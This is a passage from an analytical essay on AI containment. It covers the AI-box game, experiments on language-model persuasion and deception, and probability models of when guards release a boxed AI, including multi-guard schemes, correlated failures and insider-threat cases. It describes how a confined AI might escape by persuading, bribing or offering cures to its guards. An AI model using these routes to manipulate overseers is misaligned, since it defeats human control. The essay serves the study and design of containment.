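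Some gatekeepers may also want the AI to win, since many of them worry about dangerous AI and a surprising release publicizes that worry. *AI-box experiment* makes the harsher charge that Yudkowsky beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. In 2002 Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the mailing list, politely asked how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and give reasons for keeping the AI confined. Yudkowsky promised to suggest this the next time.

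The volunteers may also be unusual because they came largely from a community that admires people who change their minds in response to a good argument. One commenter on Tuxedage's report suspected that its members release the AI because they take arguments too seriously. Another compared the AI player's task to persuading a hostile two-year-old to eat vegetables, where the adult's far greater intelligence does not help much. The AI's keepers might do better to choose a stubborn guard than one who enjoys debate.

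*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* points out that prison guards don't often release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are, and doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours. He almost certainly could not, because a guard has no authority to let anyone go and would lose his job and probably his freedom if he did. The rules of the game, by contrast, assume a single gatekeeper with both the power and the right to release the AI, and forbid the gatekeeper to bring in a committee. But the prisoners at Clinton needed only favours, which the game does not count as a release, so in this respect it understates the danger.

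### Secret transcripts and missing games

Yudkowsky refused to publish the conversations because he expected readers to say that they would not have fallen for that argument. He thought that without a transcript they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An AI player who faced a different gatekeeper would choose a different approach, so a reader who could resist what worked on Russell might still be persuaded by something else.

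But secrecy also hides the evidence that would answer the critics. One commenter on Datawitch's post argued that a reported release is weak evidence of a real one. The AI player might have persuaded the gatekeeper only to report a release, or might have used a real bribe. Even if the release was honest, the gatekeeper might have had a reason that would not lead a guard on the Moon to release a real AI, such as drawing attention to AI safety.

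Another commenter suggested a compromise in which a trusted third party reads the log and answers a few questions about it, such as whether the AI player offered a bribe. Tuxedage's games come closest to this. Someone else read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous game. Fraud seems unlikely to explain all the reports, particularly since the AI players described painful losses as well as wins. Another reason for privacy, according to Datawitch, is that players say different things when they expect strangers to read the log.

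One log is public. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists a game between players called MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

Selective reporting is a bigger problem than fraud. A gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to tell, while a surprising release makes a good story. One commenter on Datawitch's post had won as the gatekeeper and never reported it, and another had won "with ease" in about 2015. If AI players won 5% of all games, and people reported every release but only one refusal in ten, about 34% of the reported games would end in release. The distortion affected the expectations of at least one player, Alexei, who had been astonished that so many gatekeepers gave in and then learned that far fewer had done so than he thought.

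### One release, and how often it happens

One honest release by a person who had firmly resolved to refuse is enough to refute the claim that text alone can never change such a person's mind. The game does not have to be fair to show this, and Yudkowsky's later losses do not undo his wins. He contrasted the experiment with ordinary role-playing, in which both sides should have a fair chance. If the AI player had turned out to have no chance, that would also have answered the question.

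A guard's certainty that he would hold out is poor evidence that he would, because Datawitch felt just as sure and lost. A guard who thinks he is different from Russell or Datawitch may still be right, since Wallace and others refused.

The releases directly refute only a claim about a game. To apply them to the Moon, we have to assume that some people who would release an imaginary AI would also release a real one. That seems likely, given what staff did at Clinton, but the games do not prove it. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

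The day after he announced the first two games, Yudkowsky wrote that debates about other kinds of box would be moot if one could clearly demonstrate that "the humans cannot keep the AI in the box". The games don't demonstrate this, because human gatekeepers won about half of Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's games against people playing the AI. Whether humans could keep a real AI in the box depends on how much better it would do than those players.

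A real AI would probably do better than the AI players, who were only human and had just a few hours. Datawitch expected to have no chance against a superintelligence in eight-hour shifts every day. An AI in a box could also study the same guard for years, and it would need to succeed only once.

The argument is less convincing if refusal does not depend on winning the debate. A gatekeeper who just keeps saying no has no reasoning for a cleverer opponent to defeat. The anonymous gatekeeper tried something like this against Tuxedage, planning to keep the talk on subjects that were easy not to take seriously. It worked for a long time, but then Tuxedage said something the gatekeeper could not help caring about, and the gatekeeper recovered only just in time. The gatekeeper later thought that resistance to Tuxedage had little to do with most forms of intelligence. If so, clever guards have no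 special protection, and it is harder to predict how much an AI would gain from being more intelligent than its guards.

### Games with language models

A human plays the AI in these games, but current language models already persuade people better than skilled humans do in text conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found a similar advantage over people paid to persuade, although the models' influence fell over repeated conversations once people saw that the models were unreliable. That decline may matter more than the initial advantage for a guard who talks with the same AI for months.

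Researchers have also built containment games in which language models play both sides. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), one model plays an AI trying to escape and another plays a monitor trying to contain it. Each chooses its actions month by month, and a narrator describes what happens. If the monitor catches an attempt, it can return the AI to an earlier state. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) studies persuasion between models in a social hierarchy and draws on the Stanford prison experiment. At least one hobbyist has set up the AI-box game itself with Claude as the AI. Researchers can easily compare many pairs of models in such games, but a model playing a guard has no relatives who might need a cure and no fear of dying, so its refusals are weak evidence that a person would refuse.

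A more useful experiment would have a current model play the AI against human gatekeepers. The researchers could register every game in advance to guard against selective reporting, and pay the gatekeepers enough for refusing that they cared about winning. They could also recruit gatekeepers who have no interest in AI safety. The same model could play hundreds of games, so the results would not depend on one gifted player. An independent reader could check the logs without publishing them.

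Such an experiment would finally measure how often gatekeepers release the AI, at least in a game with an imaginary cure. The keepers of a real AI would need many games to be reassured. Even if 60 gatekeepers in a row refused, by the rule of three the release rate could still be as high as 5% per game.

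## How well current AI persuades people

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best measurements of AI persuasion come from studies about smaller matters. Researchers have had language models argue with tens of thousands of people about quiz answers, government policies, conspiracy theories, investments and food supplements. None of these people had the power to release an AI. But unlike the AI-box games, the studies have control groups and count the people who weren't persuaded as carefully as those who were.

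### A quiz with a bad adviser

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes a quiz in which 888 people answered ten questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either one of 354 people paid extra for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that the partner's advice might not help them.

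People gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The gap was widest when the persuader argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%). People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, while those Claude tried to mislead got only 55.1% right. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the human persuaders only at misleading people.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further one, while the humans did as well at the end as at the beginning. Nearly all of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who remained at least 80% sure of the right answer after Claude argued for a wrong one had followed Claude 72.6% of the time before that, and followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards. In the same situation,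 the rate for human persuaders barely fell.

But the quiz takers could catch a falsehood only if they already knew the answer. A guard who hears about unfamiliar biology from an alien program will catch very few falsehoods. And a hostile AI can stay honest as long as honesty serves its goals, as in the trades for cures.

### Debating champions and professional fundraisers

The human persuaders in the quiz had a reason to try hard but no special skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much harder test, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. For most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

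| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
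| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, and even the highest, 9.9 points, is four points below the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

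Speed seems to explain the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

In a final experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Those who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

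When the researchers asked again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared too.

### Arguing for something false

To get out of its box, an AI may have to argue for a false conclusion, such as that it is harmless. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether arguing for falsehoods makes a model less persuasive. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a model argue for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of these theories false.

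A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised people's belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, and the ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. People also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory, and their trust in AI grew more. Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing the largest changes. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

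Straight after the conversation, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation went through its false claims. This correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. But this is close to the best case for a correction, because it came within minutes from someone who knew which claims were false and could say that the model had been instructed to mislead. A colleague who reads the guard's conversation the next morning would not know these things.

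When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about a third of its effect without that instruction, and it argued against them almost as effectively as before. This matters for the Moon case because the model raised belief mainly by selecting and arranging true statements to suggest something false. Keepers who check every factual claim could still be misled.

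In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude raised belief the most, but only 41% of its claims were false, compared with more than 80% for Grok and Gemini, so more lying did not obviously help.

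### Decisions about health

Health is the most relevant subject because the AI promises a cure, but the evidence there is weaker. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate them. A second group talked with a model that had the same goal but no such instructions. The third group only read cards with one-sided arguments.

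In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked better, and the other had fewer or better-known side effects. The table compares the model with the cards using odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards, and 2 means it doubled the odds.

| Result | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
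| Changed sides, model told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Changed sides, model given only the goal | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Committed money, model told to manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Committed money, model given only the goal | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

Among people who at first preferred the other supplement, 55% of those who talked with the manipulative model switched, compared with 46% of those who read the cards. But the share of people willing to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement was almost the same (11% with the model and 10% with the cards). The model clearly got more people to commit money only in finance.

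People may be easier to manipulate about their health than these results suggest. The health cards were hard to beat because they looked like reviews by other users and were unusually convincing. People also found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable on this subject, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training held it back. Participants were also choosing a sleeping aid, which is very different from trying to save a child.

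### Facts, feelings and personal details

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and so did drawing out the listener's own experiences and listening sympathetically, though psychologists had recommended both strategies.

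Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the claims did not have to be true. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. In the experiments with the debaters, whether people thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much it got wrong.

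Emotional appeals did poorly in these studies. Akbulut and colleagues found that people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it blamed some other group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because its listener is already resisting. In difficult cases, the program that counted the appeals agreed with human readers only 57% of the time. Among the human persuaders who faced the AI, those who relied on stories, values or sympathetic listening did about as well as those who relied on facts.

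But nearly all of this evidence concerns strangers' opinions about politics, a subject few people feel strongly about. The four appeals to the guard depend on something he already cares about, and no model in these experiments could offer to save a participant's daughter.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) summarises conflicting results on whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its messages to the individual. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it had people's demographic details, and Matz and colleagues found that GPT-3's messages were more persuasive when matched to people's personality and values. Other experiments found that tailoring had little or no effect.

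| Experiment | What the model knew about the person | Effect of knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic details | More persuasive |
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, politics or moral values | More persuasive |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial view and reasons, in some versions also demographics and politics | 0.4 points on average, never more than 1 |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Personality scores and experience with chatbots, programming and investing | No significant effect |

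Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, may help to explain the conflict. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. They tested it with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals:

1. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, and the target is missing four of them.
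2. If the target learns two particular facts, it will choose the persuader's favourite.
3. If it learns everything, it will choose a different proposal, so the persuader has to hold something back.
4. In half of the games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other half it has to ask.

Humans or OpenAI's model o3 tried to persuade a target. At first, the target was a simple program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. In later experiments, the targets were people, first with assigned values and then with their own.

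| Target | o3, target's views hidden | o3, views shown | Humans, views hidden | Humans, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 failed almost completely unless it could see the target's views. It lost because it asked fewer questions than the human persuaders did and gave many facts instead. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted, and o3 persuaded about half of them while asking hardly any questions. The 94% in the last row comes from only 18 games, and the advantage of seeing people's own values is not significant if the games the researchers excluded are counted.

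In a political discussion, an extra argument seldom does harm, so a model can use every argument it has and gains little from knowing which one suits the listener. In the game, saying the wrong thing hurt the persuader's chances, and knowing the target helped a great deal. Persuading a guard is probably more like the game, because an AI that alarms him may not get another chance. That supports the ban on personal talk, and it suggests that guards should also keep quiet about their doubts and their disagreements with colleagues. The game is less reassuring about future models, since o3 dates from 2025 and a better planner would ask more questions.

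### What AI companies test

Google's safety framework now covers persuasion with an exploratory "critical capability level", a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and cause severe harm (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). Google used the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues to test Gemini 3 Pro and plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

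The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and left the problem to its usage rules and its guidelines for model behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic compared written arguments by its models with human ones and found that each generation of models was more persuasive than the last. In its scaling policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but set no threshold, because it thought that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough.

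Google's threshold covers people who misuse a model, but the keepers on the Moon have to worry about a model that persuades for its own ends. GPT-5.2's refusals show that developers can make a model reluctant to mislead, though only people who train the model themselves can do this.

### From a survey to a guard

The people in these experiments had little reason to resist. If they gave in, they lost a small bonus or changed their opinion about rail fares, and nobody had told them that their partner might be dangerous. A guard, however, knows that the AI is trying to get out and that releasing it could kill everyone.

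A general warning may not protect a guard much. The quiz takers knew that their adviser might be unhelpful and still followed Claude's wrong advice almost half the time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also cites evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. More specific warnings seem to work better. Wachowiak and colleagues report that, among 120 people, advice from a second model cut a misleading model's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%.

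A guard could also move some points on an attitude scale and still refuse to release the AI. Suppose he rates his agreement with "we should let it out" at 3 out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods they studied would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Even a 26.5-point shift would leave the guard at about 30, still opposed. However, most issues in these experiments were ones on which people could easily imagine changing their minds, so the figures may not apply to someone so firmly opposed.

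People can also change their minds without acting on the new belief. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a model had argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, although private belief had moved as far as it did in the other direction. The researchers suggest that people are careful about spreading something that might be false and could damage their reputation. A guard has much stronger reasons to be careful. But the donations show that people do act when the request is small and seems kind, and an AI might first ask a guard for favours of that kind.

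Time favours the AI, though it is hard to say by how much. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose each conversation moves a guard by 12 points and its effect fades at that rate. With one conversation a month, the total levels off at

12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20 points.

With one conversation a day, the same calculation gives about 400 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Later conversations must therefore add much less than the first, but experiments with a single conversation cannot measure how much less. The slow fading also makes a week's delay before each concession less useful, because most of the AI's effect on the guard's opinion will probably remain.

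The comparison with the debaters suggests that keepers would be better protected if they capped the AI's messages at about fifty words and delivered them a minute and a half apart. In the experiment, these limits removed the AI's entire advantage over the best humans. The AI would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and the limits would have less effect on an AI that didn't persuade by making many claims.

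The keepers can also choose guards who are hard to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were more resistant. Education made only a modest difference, and they detected no difference by age or politics. If these patterns hold outside the survey, a frequent user who distrusts AI seems a better guard than a well-educated person who trusts it.

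### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

All of this describes current models, and a boxed superintelligence would be far more capable. Yudkowsky assumes that it would also be correspondingly more persuasive, but that does not follow if there is a limit to how much words can influence a person, however intelligent the writer.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict such a limit, and their own data offer some support. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, doubling the 11.8-point effect of their best model would take about 25 million times as much computing power. Greater skill also seems to make humans only slightly more persuasive. Debaters who averaged nine years of competition and had done a day's paid research were less than four points more persuasive than random online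 workers.

Reading speed also limits the AI's main advantage. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a reply from the AI took more than a minute to read, and reading probably filled at least half of the conversation. A faster AI could not have conveyed many more claims. A guard who has decided to refuse can also stop reading.

However, current AI is already well above the level of the debating champions, which anyone who had looked only at humans might have taken as the ceiling. Later training can also make a model more persuasive without more computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, of roughly the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. These experiments measure how well familiar kinds of argument work when a model delivers more of them, so they can't show what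 a much more intelligent system would say. o3's failure against the simple program suggests that even models that persuade better than most humans have not yet learned to plan around what their listener knows.

A limit on how far AI can persuade people on average would also protect the guards less than it seems, because people vary and the AI needs to persuade only the most persuadable guard. In the quiz, some people followed Claude's advice only once in ten questions and others every time. In the conspiracy experiments, the difference between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of people and 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter.

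There is probably a limit to how far one conversation can persuade a given person, and persuasiveness rises so slowly with computing power that it is doubtful a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. But nobody knows where that limit is, and it helps the guards only if the AI reaches it before they give in. The limit also wouldn't apply to the AI's strongest move, which is to offer a guard something he wants. A father may accept a working cure for his daughter without changing any of his beliefs about the danger. The strength of the offer depends on what the AI can do for him, and a more intelligent AI can do more even if it is no more eloquent.

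## Whether release becomes certain with time, and whether more guards help

An AI that fails to persuade its guards this month can try again next month. Hippke and Learned conclude, without giving a calculation, that if the AI has any chance of escape in each period, it "will be free at some point of time".

### A constant chance of release

Suppose that an AI still in its box has the same chance p of release every month. The guards then hold out for n months with probability

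(1 − p)^n.

However small p is, the chance that the box stays closed falls towards zero as n grows. At 1% a month, half of such boxes would be open after 69 months and about 70% after ten years. At 0.1% a month, about 11% would be open after ten years, and it would take a century to reach 70%.

In *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman applies the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, which he compares to Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with one bullet in a 600-chambered revolver has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month. They may live for several years, but they eventually die. Hellman thought that the small daily risks of accident and escalation made nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century. His *Rethinking National Security* uses a lower risk of 1 in 500 per year, which still adds up to nearly 1 in 6 over an 80-year life.

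*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) advises treating any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", because people who accept one small risk of ruin and survive will find the next one equally reasonable. By that standard, the keepers should never run the program. But the advice is too strict for people who can stop taking the risk. A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin must be repeated about 6,900 times before ruin is as likely as not, and someone who takes it ten times faces a total risk of 0.1%.

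### A chance that shrinks

The formula assumes that p never changes, whereas Hippke and Learned assume only that it is never zero. If p_t is the chance of release in month t, the chance that the guards hold out forever is

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × (1 − p_3) × …

This product stays above zero if every p_t is below 1 and the sum of all the p_t is finite. If the sum grows without limit, release is certain. *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy* (Steel, 2014) gives an example of each case. An accident may never happen if its yearly chance falls by 1% of its current value every year. It is certain to happen if the chance in year n is proportional to 1/n, because the chance then falls too slowly for the sum to stay finite.

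Here is the same contrast for boxes on the Moon:

| Monthly chance of release | Open after 10 years | Open after 100 years | Ever open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 70% | Over 99.99% | Certain |
| Always 0.1% | 11% | 70% | Certain |
| 1% at first, then falling by a hundredth of its value each month | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 1% divided by the number of the month (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | 5% | 7% | Certain |

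The third box shows that Hippke and Learned's sentence is false as written. The box's chance of release is above zero in every month, yet it has a 37% chance of never opening. The fourth box is certain to open eventually, but any sensible keeper would prefer it to the third, because it would take roughly 10^30 months to reach a 50% chance of having opened, far longer than the age of the universe.

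Steel also proves a result that would repair the argument. Suppose that, however long the AI has been in the box, its chance of getting out later is at least some fixed number ε above zero. Let P be the chance that it ever gets out, and P_n the chance that it is out by month n.

1. Either the AI is out by month n, or it is still inside and has at least a chance ε of getting out later. So P ≥ P_n + ε(1 − P_n).
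2. As n grows, P_n approaches P, which gives P ≥ P + ε(1 − P).
3. This can be true only if P = 1.

Steel calls this a simple version of Murphy's law. To use it, Hippke and Learned would have to show that the keepers can't reduce the remaining chance of release towards zero, and that depends on what the keepers do.

### What moves the chance up or down

A fixed end date lowers the total chance of release most. If the keepers run the AI for two years and then destroy the computer, that total is 21% if the monthly chance is 1%, and 2.4% if it is 0.1%. The chance of a later release is then zero unless somebody runs the stored message again, so keepers who save a copy in case they need it later have not eliminated the risk.

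Having fewer conversations also helps, because the risk comes from the conversations rather than from time passing. If each conversation carries a 0.1% chance of release, an oracle that has one conversation a month has an 11% chance of being released within ten years. With one every night, the chance is 97%.

The monthly chance of release may also rise as the AI learns what its guards care about, or as the guards get tired or careless. If it starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% of its value each month, 39% of boxes will be open after ten years, compared with 11% if it stays at 0.1%. The chance could also fall as guards gain experience. In the quiz, people who had caught Claude misleading them followed its advice less often.

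Experience with dangerous materials suggests that guards do get careless. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, describes a 2012 break-in at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown sick of checking them. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, the staff switched off the better of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door kept triggering it, so any employee who wanted to steal material would have known which day to choose.

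Organisations also relax their rules as time passes after a disaster. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the European aviation regulator, EASA, recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In July 2016, after what RTÉ reported were talks with the industry, EASA revised its advice to let airlines decide for themselves, based partly on how well they knew their crews. It later reinstated the original recommendation.

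Events outside the guards' control can suddenly change the chance of release. Hellman (2022) estimates in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the world used to pull the trigger in nuclear roulette once every fifteen years, but has pulled it once a year since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### What ten quiet years prove

Holding out for ten years does not prove that the box is safe, though its keepers may feel that it does. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which is about human settlements in space, warns that a successful decade cannot by itself support a claim about a century. In its example, a settlement needs a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 10,000 to have a 99% chance of surviving for a hundred years. Ten years without a catastrophe are far too few to show that the risk is this low, since even if the yearly chance were 26%, one settlement in twenty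 would get through its first ten years. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show it.

The keepers would therefore have to rely on the design of their institution, because its record could not reassure them in time.

### Three guards instead of one

The most obvious change to the design is to add guards. The AI-box game forbids the gatekeeper to bring in a committee, so its results don't show how much extra guards would help.

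Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning over any given guard in a year, and its success with one has no effect on the others. If three guards must all agree to a release, the chance of release that year is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If any two of the three can release the AI, the chance is 21.6%. If any one of them can, it is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, which is more than double the 30% chance with a single guard.

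The military applies the safer rule to nuclear weapons. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) notes that two people are routinely required to handle them, and that the forces guarding Russia's weapons require three. Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but that is weak evidence for the rule, since we don't know how many people have wanted to. The rule requires two or three times as many staff, and work stops when one of them is ill.

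The keepers should let any one guard destroy the AI. If each of three guards had a 30% chance of being unable to set off the bombs, roughly the share of people who spared the pleading robot, at least one would set them off 97% of the time. But one frightened guard could then destroy a harmless AI.

These calculations treat the guards as independent. Now add a 10% chance that the AI finds one argument that moves all three at once. The chance of a joint release becomes

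0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³ = 12.4%.

| Guards | All must agree, independent | All must agree, 10% shared risk | Any one can release, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% | 97% |

After the third guard, additional ones hardly help, because the shared risk accounts for most of what is left.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, finds the same limit when he asks how to preserve data forever. If each hard drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, an owner who adds one independent copy a year and replaces the drives that fail has a 29% chance of never losing the data. By the same calculation, keepers who started with three guards and added one a year would have a 96% chance of never releasing the AI, if release required every guard to agree. But Eubanks points out that any constant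 yearly chance of losing every copy at once, for instance to a comet, makes the loss certain in the long run. If something had a 1% chance each year of swaying all the guards at once, the keepers would have at most a 37% chance of going a century without releasing the AI.

This supports Hippke and Learned's conclusion better than their own sentence does. It is hard to imagine an institution that keeps reducing the chance of every shared failure, including wars and coups, for as long as the AI runs. If the keepers never set an end date, release is probably inevitable.

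### Why guards fail together

The guards on the Moon talk with the same AI and live in the same few rooms. If one guard's daughter is dying, the others will have heard about her every day and may want him to have the cure almost as much as he does. Careful selection adds to the problem, because guards chosen for the same temperament and given the same training will have similar blind spots. An argument that persuades one of them is then more likely to persuade the next.

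In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. As Bunn and Sagan explain, the thieves kidnapped both managers' families. The two-manager rule protected the bank against one dishonest manager, but not against a threat that worked on both. Two bodyguards of Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, conspired and killed her in October 1984. Both were Sikhs, and the army had moved against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple that June. One was a longtime bodyguard and a favourite of hers.

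Such conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. We can't infer from this how often guards conspire, because the database leaves out everyone who committed no crime. Still, none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Guards can also weaken each other without conspiring. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding security forces could make nuclear sites less secure. Besides failures that hit everyone at once, he described shirking, where each guard relies on the others, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. A guard who knows that two colleagues must also agree may agree more readily himself. If that raised each guard's chance of agreeing from 30% to 67%, three guards would be no better than one deciding alone.

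In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the shared failure. But the results of such models depend heavily on their assumptions. In Sagan's example of shirking, each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six achieves nothing. When Bunn instead had each new guard lower effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force became far more effective and never collapsed. He added that there are no public data on how strong these effects are.

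### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested a two-person rule with 192 participants. The AI's private bargain with a guard is a kind of bribe, and the experiment worked like this:

1. A client offers an official a bribe, which the experimenter triples.
2. The official accepts or rejects it.
3. An official who has accepted can do the client a favour. This brings the client 16 points, costs the official 4 and costs outsiders 24.
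4. The same people play for ten rounds.

In some groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received as much as a single official would have, and 42% when they had to share the bribe. If the members of a pair had decided independently, the rate should have been around 6%. Schikora concludes from the pairs' messages that they were better at working out how to earn the most over ten rounds, and that talk of profit crowded out concern for others. The increase came from the larger bribes. Pairs were, if anything, slightly less likely than single officials to go along with small ones.

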